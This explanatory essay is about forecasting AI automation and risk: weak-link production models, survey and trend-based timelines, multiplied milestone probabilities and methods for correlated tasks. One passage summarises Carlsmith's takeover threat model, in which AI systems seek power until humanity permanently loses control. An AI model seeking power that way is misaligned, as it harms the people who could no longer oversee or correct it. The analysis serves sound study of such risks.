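The weak-link calculations depend on what happens to people whose tasks AI takes over. The example of ten tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 assumed that everyone stayed on their original task. If workers can move freely to the tasks where they are most useful, making nine tasks ten times as productive raises output to 6.8 times its original level instead of 5.3. If the nine become infinitely productive, all the workers move to the tenth, so ten times as much of it gets done and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

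Jones and Tonetti's figure of 19% also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If the resources freed from a third of the economy raised the output of the other two-thirds by half, the gain would be 78%. That figure is optimistic, because someone who used to draft contracts cannot start rewiring buildings the next week. But the difference between the two figures means that part of what looks like a permanent limit is the time people need to retrain. Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations do let workers move, and assume they are all equally good at whatever tasks remain.

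AI may also take over the work of connecting tasks, which people have often assumed would protect jobs. Gupta and Kumar argue that an AI agent given a goal can plan the steps, do them and check the result without handing control back to a person. They imagine a company where one person reviews the work of fifty bookkeeping agents. Such a company would have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the tasks that agents do badly.

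Their own index is weak evidence that this will happen soon. It predicts that 93% of 236 office, sales and healthcare occupations will reach "moderate" risk in the San Francisco area by 2030, but the highest scores are below 0.5, and "high" risk starts at 0.65. They decide whether agents can handle a task without people by looking for words such as "negotiate" or "diagnose" in its description, and they admit that this misses many tasks. The index ranks judges among the most exposed occupations, although society might not accept replacing them with software, however well it performed.

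A more basic objection is that AI could remove many limits at once. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the version of their paper that the blogger discusses, the fastest case, with an elasticity of 0.2, reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as looking after a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 general-purpose robots will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because what AI learns on one task now carries over to others. Weak links such as energy supply would remain, but few would involve human labour.

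Much of this dispute is about how correlated the automation of different tasks is. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from seventy years in which tasks were automated gradually, while Bayesian Investor treats most of the remaining physical tasks as depending on one advance in robotics. If Bayesian Investor is right, those seventy years are a poor guide to future automation. But the blogger's 2030 date depends on robot hardware improving quickly, and the main evidence offered is AI's progress on cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to physical ones. Parents may also not trust a robot to look after a kindergarten class, even if it can rewire a building.

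The elasticity is also uncertain. Estimates come from past changes in wages, prices and equipment, and the formula assumes that the same value would hold if a third of all work became free. Over decades, firms may redesign products to need less of a scarce task, which would make tasks easier to substitute than short-run data suggest. Jones and Tonetti's calculations include elasticities of 0.3 and 0.75. The gain from automating a third of the economy is 19% at 0.3 and more than 200% at 0.75.

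### When one broken link is enough

When output depends on every task in a chain, the benefits of AI are delayed, but harm can become easier. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Large gains require AI to take over the vast majority of such tasks, while an attacker may need to break only one link in the chain. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

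The benefit depends on AI succeeding at nearly all the tasks (close to an all-of total), but a single success can be enough to cause harm (an any-of total). Suppose a service depends on ten systems, and the chances for each system are independent. If AI has a 50% chance of learning to run each one, there is a 0.1% chance that it can run all ten. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one breaks and the service stops. Shared bottlenecks would bring the two figures closer together.

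The attacker has weak links too, such as the physical stages of causing a disease outbreak. Many services also have backups, so the failure of one system doesn't stop them. Jones's argument is strongest where an attack is almost entirely digital and its target has no backup.

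## Forecasting when every required task can be done

The large gains that Jones describes arrive only when AI can do nearly every task, so anyone who wants to date them needs the date of the last task, not the typical one. If Tᵢ is the date when AI becomes able to do task i, then

date for all tasks = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

The date when every required task can be done falls before 2040 only if every task's date does. It is the latest of the task dates, so it can be much later than the separate forecasts suggest.

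### The last of ten dates

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and a forecaster expects AI to become able to do each one in 2036. Her uncertainty about each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four years. If the dates are independent, the chance that AI can do all ten tasks by 2036 is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. With ten chances of a delay, at least one task is nearly always late, so the average date for the last task is 2042, six years later than she expects for any single task.

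To add correlation, we can split the uncertainty about each date into a shared part and a part specific to the task:

Tᵢ = 2036 + 4 × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

Z is a common factor, such as the general pace of AI progress, and Eᵢ is the variation specific to task i. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two dates. The common factor moves all ten dates equally, so only the task-specific parts can make one task later than the rest. At a correlation of 0.75, those parts have a standard deviation of 4 × √0.25, or two years. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54. The last date therefore averages 2036 + 2 × 1.54, or 2039, compared with 2036 + 4 × 1.54, or 2042, if the dates are independent.

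| | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.75 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average date of the last task | 2042 | 2039 | 2036 |
| Standard deviation of that date | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 4 years |
| Chance that AI can do all ten by 2036 | 0.1% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that AI can do all ten by 2042 | 50% | 79% | 93% |

Correlation between the task dates makes the last one earlier on average but harder to predict. The middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 2038 to 2046 if the dates are independent, and from about 2033 to 2045 at a correlation of 0.75. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence is therefore only slightly wrong about the latest plausible date, but she dismisses plausible early dates.

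The error grows with the number of tasks. With a thousand tasks, the last date averages 2049 if the dates are independent and 2042 if their correlation is 0.75. The error shrinks if one task is clearly harder than the others. If she expects nine tasks in 2036 and the tenth in 2050, the tenth will nearly always be last, and the overall forecast will be about 2050 whatever the correlation. Her time is then better spent on the tenth task than on estimating how the other nine are linked.

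### Every task and every occupation

Experts who are asked in a survey when AI will be able to do every task have to do something like this calculation in their heads. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern whether machines could do the work, not whether employers adopt them.

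Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents to the AI Impacts survey put it decades later. The newest answers date from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, and of full automation of every occupation by 2098. For the previous wave, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and compared their answers with those of 2022.

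| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations ÷ wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Researchers have brought both dates forward roughly in proportion, so the gap has almost halved while the ratio in the last column has stayed near four. This looks more like a steady effect of the questions than a response to news about particular jobs. According to Portfolio, the survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

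AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the probability that a milestone will arrive by a given year, and the other half for the year by which it has a given probability of arriving. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, all the questions about dates come in both versions, so this difference in framing cannot by itself explain why forecasts for tasks differ from forecasts for occupations.

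The questions asked beforehand may better explain the difference. In the 2023 survey, people who dated full automation first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. This drew their attention to a limiting task. Someone who reads only "every task" may instead picture a typical task and give its date, which would be an aggregation error.

This mistake could be large enough to produce the whole gap. If the dates for O*NET's 18,796 tasks were independent, the latest would fall about four standard deviations after the average. A standard deviation of 14 years would put 56 years between the typical task and the last. If the dates had a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation would have to be 28 years to produce the same 56-year gap. Neither standard deviation is absurd for forecasts that reach into the next century, but this doesn't show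 that respondents made the mistake.

They may also have understood the definitions differently. "Task" could suggest something with a clear answer, like an exam question, while "occupation" brings to mind a judge's authority or a nurse's rapport with patients. Strictly read, the definition of "task" covers those too, but a busy respondent may not notice.

The way AI Impacts combines the answers is less likely to explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. It fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so a minority who expect a milestone only in the distant future can push the 50% date back a long way. But in 2023 the gap also appeared at the 10% point, where such people matter less. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. The second wait, 14 years, is 3.5 times the first, which is close to the ratio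 at 50%.

Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. In another project, however, the same people answered related questions inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. These forecasts can't both be right, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old Atari game, but only a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070.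 Those two forecasts could be consistent, because replacing all labour requires far more than passing four tests.

The survey gap therefore probably comes from the wording and from what respondents pictured, and cannot be read as the time between the last task and the last job. AI Impacts' reanalysis pools the answers to the two questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if both questions are noisy measures of the same date. But if people asked about tasks tended to picture a typical one, the answers about occupations are closer to what an all-of total requires, and the pooled dates are too early. Asking the same people both questions, and having half of them name the hardest task first, would help distinguish these explanations.

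The respondents also answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The dates they gave are now a better guide to how people answer such questions than to when the milestones will be reached.

### From a coding trend to an automated coder

Forecasters can instead estimate the date from measured trends. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, did this in April 2025 by estimating when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close the gaps between the benchmark and real programming work, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback.

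The time needed to close gaps like these depends heavily on whether developers work on them one after another or all at once. Suppose there are six gaps, each taking six months on average with a standard deviation of two months. Closing them in sequence takes 36 months on average whatever the correlation between their durations, although a correlation of 0.75 raises the standard deviation of the total from 4.9 months to 10.7. If developers work on all six at once, the total time is that of the longest gap, which averages 8.5 months if the durations are independent and 7.3 months at a correlation of 0.75. Correlation also affects the spread of the longest gap, but in this example its effects are smaller than the difference between working in sequence and working on all six at once.

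The current model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has no such list. It replaced the earlier version in December 2025 and put full automation of coding three to five years later than that version had, largely because AI Futures Project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to an all-of total, because a company that kept only the AI would be stuck if the AI could not do an essential part of the work.

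The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the model estimates the level at which AI alone can do them all. At first the forecasters estimated this level by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) adds two other methods, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

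Coding uplift gets the most weight, and a simplified version shows how the extrapolation works. The forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

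months needed = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21

This gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. If uplift is now only 1.2, near the top of the range in one METR study, the wait is 33 months. If it is 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the group infers from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 15 months. METR believed its own figures were too low, and Anthropic's employees may overrate the help they get, so the starting point and the trend are both uncertain.

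A limiting task could also stop the trend before it reaches 20. If programmers still had to spend a tenth of their former working time on things AI couldn't do, uplift could never exceed 10, however fast AI did the rest. In the full model, no such limit is permanent, because the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so eventually no task is left for people. The forecasters chose this curve because they find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important part of coding. Another setting determines whether AI can do the last few tasks soon after the others or whether they form a long tail of harder ones.

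The August update doesn't give separate durations for the remaining gaps, so it gives no correlation between them. But its model implies a strong one, because all coding tasks lie on the same scale of effective compute. A shortage of chips would therefore delay every task that AI cannot yet do. This is close to the case of perfect correlation in the ten-task example, and the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do the last task comes mostly from how fast capability grows and how much capability the hardest task needs. The model would be too optimistic if some task depended on something that grows separately from effective compute.

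The forecasters allow for this by adjusting the model's results. Eli Lifland moves his dates later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead suspects that AI's judgement and its alignment with what its users want may improve more slowly than its technical skill. If coding requires both, the slower one determines when it can be automated. He lowers the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. He also gives a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps make the later stage, in which AI improves AI, take at least six months.

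Kokotajlo's forecast is more confident than the model's because all three extrapolation methods gave him about the same date, "independently" in his words. But the methods are not fully independent, since they all rely on the same projection of effective compute and he chose the settings for each. The forecasters may also, according to the update, have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. Mixing the methods is right when they are rival estimates of one date, but when each date is for a different thing that has to be in place, the forecast should use the latest one.

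Recent revisions show that forecasts for different milestones move closely together. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before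 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

So one report changed the expected dates of several milestones at once, as a common factor would. The milestones also affect one another, since an AI that can write all the code speeds up work on whatever AI still cannot do. An AI that can do a researcher's job needs both coding skill and "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, so it arrives only when the later of the two does. The blogger thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people consider research taste the main limiting factor, and puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

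### Multiplying milestones

Another approach fixes the year and multiplies the probabilities of everything that has to happen by then. In 2023 Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer used it to estimate the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They set a high bar, which was roughly that AI can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

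| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Industry develops and mass-produces cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
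| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's ten probabilities is 0.4%. They argued that a product above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. The ten would need a geometric mean of about 79%, whereas theirs have a geometric mean of about 58%. (The geometric mean is the value that gives the same product when every factor equals it.)

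In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had applied the same method to AI catastrophe, estimating the probability that six things would all be true by 2070. The first three were that it becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%), that people have strong incentives to build it (80%), and that making it safe is much harder than making something that only looks safe (40%). The other three were that some of these systems then seek power in very damaging ways (65%), that this power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

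Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, calls the typical error in such arguments the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages and suggested a 50% chance at each, which multiply to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

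If a candidate in a six-stage race is equally likely to have a 90% chance or a 10% chance at every stage, his chance at any one stage is 50% before the race begins. His chance of passing all six is 27%, not the 2% found by multiplying six 50% chances together, because a candidate who passes the early stages is more likely to be a strong one. Similarly, an attacker who completes the early steps of a cyberattack is more likely to be skilled enough to complete the rest.

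Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should use conditional probabilities still adjust too little, because an imagined success changes their minds less than a real one would. They may also list stages that are not all necessary, and so overlook other routes to the same result.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer reply that their factors are already conditional, and Carlsmith's are too. If so, multiplying them is exactly right, whatever the correlation between the steps. A critic then has to argue that particular numbers are too low for a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. Small errors of this kind compound. If Carlsmith should have raised each of his first five factors by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, his total would double to 10%.

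For Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, the factors most open to this objection are robots and chips. AGI that learns faster than people and works for $25 an hour could presumably help design both. But raising both factors to 90% only increases the total from 0.4% to 1.2%. The last five factors may also count some risks twice. If a forecaster already had the risk of war in mind when putting industrial growth at 46%, the separate factor for war would count it again. But dropping all five only raises the total to about 1%. The low total comes mostly from the first three steps, which together have a 4% chance, and especially from the 16% chance given to the cost step.

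The sharp disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore not mainly about correlation. The project's 35% to 65% chance for white-collar work before 2028 is for an easier milestone, since it doesn't require robots. But Sanders and Allyn-Feuer gave only a 24% chance by 2043 to their first two steps, which are the closest match.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a question does not always lower the answer. Hadshar reports that superforecasters asked directly gave a 3.8% chance of AI transforming the economy by 2070. When the tournament's organisers put the superforecasters' answers to narrower questions into an existing model of computing needs, the result was about 35%. The superforecasters had not endorsed that model, so the difference may reflect its assumptions more than their thinking.

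### The dispute over Froolow's survey

In 2022 Froolow, who has a background in health economics, used Carlsmith's six steps to argue that people overestimate the risk of out-of-control AGI. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, without a deadline for the catastrophe. Their own overall estimates roughly matched the products of their answers for the six steps, which suggests that they were not simply forgetting to condition. (They could also have adjusted one set of answers to fit the other.)

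To see how uncertain the total was, Froolow had a computer pick an answer to each of the six questions at random, usually from different people, multiply the six answers, and repeat this many times. Most of the products were small because one low answer is enough to make a product low. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

Picking the answer for each step separately treats the answers as uncorrelated. One commenter imagined two respondents forecasting six steps, Aida, who puts every step at 10%, and Bjorn, who puts every step at 99%. Their estimates for all six steps together are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer picks one of the two at random for each step, the average product is only 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because nearly every draw includes some of Aida's low answers. The commenter thought real experts differ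 in this way, since someone optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the others. SaferAI avoids the problem in its cyber risk models by taking all the factors in a run from one expert.

Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method. He found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, though he thought most of it involved the question of how hard alignment is. Another commenter then suggested a test. If the answers were uncorrelated, shuffling them between people should make no difference, so comparing the shuffled products with each person's own product would measure the effect. Froolow ran the comparison:

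| | Simple average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Froolow estimated that ignoring the correlation had lowered his result by about half, "give or take". The simple average falls by 45% and the geometric mean by 30%, though some of the difference could come from respondents who skipped questions. He did not consider an error of this size fatal when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

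The choice of average affects the result more than the correlation does. When each person's answers are kept together, the simple average is 17.3% and the geometric mean is 2.3%. Froolow preferred the geometric mean, which gives more weight to very low estimates, but thought that no single figure could replace the full range. A commenter replied with a bet on two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance that both land heads is then either 1% or 49%, and someone deciding whether to bet should use the simple average, 25%. Using the geometric mean of the odds, about 10%, would lead them to turn down good bets. This argument for the simple average is strong if each respondent's view is a possible state of the world, but weaker if the extreme answers are mostly mistakes that pooling should reduce.

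The same distinction affects whether to shuffle the answers. If some respondents gave six high answers because they have a coherent view of how AI will develop, those answers belong together, and shuffling creates combinations that nobody believes. If they were in a gloomy mood, the correlation is an error that shuffling partly removes. Froolow's survey recorded the numbers but too little of the reasoning to tell which explanation is right.

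## Methods for correcting a total

Froolow could check how much correlation mattered because each of his respondents had answered all six questions. Most forecasters have one probability per task and no such record, so they have to learn how the tasks are linked in some other way. They can choose from five methods:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What she gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
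| Bounds | The single probabilities | The lowest and highest possible total | The range is often too wide to use |
| Conditional questions | Experts who can judge one task given the results of others | The total itself | Small errors multiply |
| Forecasting the bottleneck first | A named cause and its probability | One total with the cause and one without | It may be the wrong cause, or one of several |
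| Simulation | The form and strength of the dependence | The chance of every possible count | Many forms fit the same correlation |
| Testing the whole task | An AI model and many attempts | A direct measurement | It covers only the model tested |

These methods give very different results for the ten tasks from earlier, each of which AI has a 30% chance of managing by the end of next year.

### What bounds can settle

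For the ten tasks, bounds alone put the chance of success at all ten between 0% and 30%, and the chance of at least one success between 30% and 100%. Even ranges this wide can settle a decision. A company that would build a product only if AI had at least a 40% chance of succeeding at all ten tasks can drop the idea without learning anything about correlation. If its threshold were 5%, it would need another method, because the true chance could be above or below that.

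Bounds also assume that the single probabilities are correct. If each task really has a 40% chance, the upper limit for all ten rises to 40%. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* gives an example in which poor knowledge of the separate inputs widens the range more than dependence does. Inspectors have to decide how many imported animals to test for a disease, knowing only roughly how common it is and what an outbreak would cost. If every input is independent, the chance of a loss above 3 million is between 0% and 48%. Allowing any dependence between the outbreak inputs and the accuracy of the test widens this only to between 0% and 53%.

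A forecaster can work out the bounds by hand for yes-or-no tasks, but models with many uncertain quantities require a great deal of computing. Twenty inputs, each divided into five slices, already make about 95 trillion combinations.

### Asking for conditional probabilities

To get an all-of total, a forecaster can ask an expert for the chance that the first task succeeds, then the second if the first succeeds, and so on up to the tenth if the other nine succeed. The total is the product of the ten answers. For an any-of total, the forecaster asks for the chance that each task fails if all the earlier ones fail, then subtracts the product from 1. Either total requires only ten probabilities, while describing every possible pattern of results would take 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023.

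*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023), on turning experts' knowledge into statistical models, recommends a nested order of questions. Each question adds one imagined result to the earlier ones, so the expert never has to forget any. The method also lets the analyst stop after a few levels and assume that further results would change nothing, but this can make the total too low. Suppose the right answers for the ten tasks begin 30%, 60% and 72% and keep rising to 91%, which gives a total of 4.5%. An analyst who stopped after the third question and used 72% for the rest would get 1.3%.

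People find conditional questions hard. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, review the mistakes that psychologists have found:

- People swap the two halves of the question. Doctors have confused the chance of a positive test given a disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test.
- They give higher probabilities when they see a cause. In one experiment, 69 people thought a girl was more likely to have blue eyes if her mother did than the other way round, and 21 thought the reverse. Only 75 gave the right answer, that the two are equally likely.
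- They rate a combination as likelier than one of its parts. Most participants in another study thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had several heart attacks than to have had several heart attacks. This breaks the upper bound on an all-of total.
- They revise their estimates too little when they learn something new.

The last mistake is especially damaging in a long chain. If an expert moves only halfway from 30% to the right answer at each of the ten tasks, she will give 45% instead of 60% for the second and 51% instead of 72% for the third. Her total will be 0.15%, about thirty times too low.

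Asking for a correlation may work better. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six ways of asking about dependence in two experiments and found that asking for a correlation was the most accurate. According to Werner and colleagues, conditional and joint probabilities were among the least accurate. But other researchers disagree about how well people judge correlations, and the studies with good results mostly asked about familiar pairs such as height and weight. Weather forecasters also learned to judge correlations well from frequent feedback. AI forecasters rarely get such feedback, so they will probably do worse.

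Participants in a pilot study with less familiar material made large errors. In *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) asked 14 graduate students and researchers how strongly emissions from groups of power stations were linked to air pollution in Alabama. Each person answered one set of questions in terms of conditional probabilities and another in terms of correlations. One set described a model fitted to real data, and the other a model with altered links. The average error was 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.23 when people gave correlations for the realistic model, but between 0.43 and 0.49 in the other three combinations. Asking for correlations therefore helped only where the links made physical sense.

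In the same study, people who were good at stating their uncertainty about single quantities were not always good at judging dependence, so a strong record on ordinary forecasts doesn't guarantee good judgments of dependence. Giving more weight to people who had judged dependence well improved the combined estimate. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging over several experts, or over several ways of asking one expert, also made correlation estimates more accurate, though each added expert or method helped less than the one before.

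Forecasting tournaments have so far provided more evidence about whether people's answers are consistent than about whether their conditional forecasts are accurate. One reason is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. When each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, about nine in ten conditional forecasts will never be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute has this problem with the method described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Experts build a simplified Bayesian network of questions whose answers would change their view of a larger one. In the AI case, the larger question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. According to the questions' page on the forecasting site Metaculus, also titled *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists took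 part, and the public can now forecast the larger question under each answer to four nearer-term ones. Forecasts of the nearer-term events can be checked once those questions are resolved, but nobody can check for decades how the events bear on the larger question.

### Forecasting the bottleneck first

If one cause links most of the tasks, a forecaster can avoid long chains of conditions by asking about the cause itself:

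total = P(cleared) × (total if cleared) + P(not cleared) × (total if not cleared)

The earlier bottleneck, reading engineering drawings, had a 50% chance of being cleared. For that bottleneck, this method gives a 0.3% chance for all ten tasks and a 50% chance for at least one. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores in a similar way, making every step of an attack depend on them.

This method also helps experts check that their forecasts are consistent. A task's chance of success if the bottleneck is cleared and its chance if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is, should average to the original forecast. Suppose an expert gives the bottleneck a 50% chance of being cleared, and gives a task a 60% chance of success if it is cleared and 0% if it isn't. Those numbers imply 30% for the task, so if she has already given it 45%, she has to change something. The method also helps experts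 update their forecasts. If a new model turns out to read drawings reliably, the chance of at least one success rises from 50% to more than 99.9%, but the chance of all ten only doubles, to 0.6%.

The result depends heavily on whether the tasks are impossible without the missing ability. Suppose each has a 5% chance without it, because someone might find a way round the drawings, and a 55% chance if the bottleneck clears. The average for each task is still 30%, but the chance of at least one success is now 70%, because small chances of a workaround add up over ten tasks. An expert who thinks of 5% as "practically impossible" and enters zero will badly underestimate the any-of total.

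Experts can also find it hard to agree on the cause. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people concerned about catastrophe from AI and people sceptical of it. The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The concerned group's top questions were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Experts may agree more easily about what prevents AI from doing an engineer's job than about human extinction. But if they name different bottlenecks, a forecaster should work out the total for each one instead of choosing between them.

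### Simulating a common factor

When the tasks seem to have something in common but nobody can name a single bottleneck, a forecaster can simulate a common factor. One of the simplest ways is the *beta-binomial model*. In each run, the computer draws a success rate from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and applies that rate to every task. The rate represents how well AI does across all the tasks in one possible future.

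Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape. The average success rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two tasks is 1 / (a + b + 1). An average of 30% and a correlation of 0.43 require a = 0.4 and b = 0.93. After k successes in a row, the chance that the next task succeeds is

(a + k) / (a + b + k)

This gives 30% for the first task, 60% for the second, 72% for the third and 91% for the tenth, as in the example of nested questions.

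Another option is a *copula*, which joins separate distributions without changing any of them. Suppose one expert has described how long rain lasts in a city and another how much falls. A copula replaces hours and millimetres with percentiles and specifies how often a high percentile for one goes with a high percentile for the other. Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommend this approach for risk analysis because the analyst can settle the separate distributions first and then add the dependence. It rests on a theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, that any joint distribution can be split into its separate distributions and a copula. Conversely, any copula can join any set of separate distributions.

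The *Gaussian copula* takes its pattern of dependence from bell curves. For the ten tasks, the computer gives each one a hidden score with a shared part, Z, and a task-specific part, E, like the task dates in the previous section:

score = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × E

A task succeeds if its score is above 0.52, which happens 30% of the time. Here r is the correlation between scores, not between successes. An r of 0.43 produces a correlation of only 0.27 between successes. To get 0.43 between successes, the forecaster has to set r to 0.64.

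Knowing the right correlation isn't enough to determine the total. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (2018) explains that a correlation coefficient determines the whole pattern of dependence only in special cases. In each of the following models, AI has a 30% chance of succeeding at each task, and every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.43. In the "breakthrough" model, AI has a 16% chance of an advance that makes success certain on all ten tasks, and otherwise has an independent 17% chance at each task.

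| Model | Second task, if the first succeeds | Third task, if the first two succeed | All ten | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bottleneck | 60% | 60% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Beta-binomial | 60% | 72% | 4.5% | 67% |
| Gaussian copula | 60% | 72% | 4.9% | 67% |
| Breakthrough | 60% | 89% | 16% | 87% |

The chance that all ten tasks succeed is about fifty times higher in the breakthrough model than in the shared-bottleneck model. Asking about pairs of tasks can't distinguish the models, but asking about a third task after two successes can. In the bottleneck model, one success already proves that the bottleneck has cleared, so a second adds no information. In the breakthrough model, the second success makes it much more likely that the breakthrough has happened.

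The correlation may also vary from one group of tasks to another. Nguyen and Fithian used a beta-binomial model with a single correlation for repeated runs of AI models on METR's tasks. In Zhao's model of the same kind of data, the correlation between two runs rises with task length. If this is right, a correlation measured on short tasks would be too low for long ones.

### When rare events coincide

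The Gaussian copula and the beta-binomial model gave almost the same answers for tasks with a 30% chance. The choice of copula matters more for rare events, because extreme outcomes become nearly independent under a Gaussian copula. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its highest 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its highest 5% too. That chance falls to 13% for the highest 1% and to 5% for the highest 0.1%. For any correlation below 1, it approaches zero as the threshold rises.

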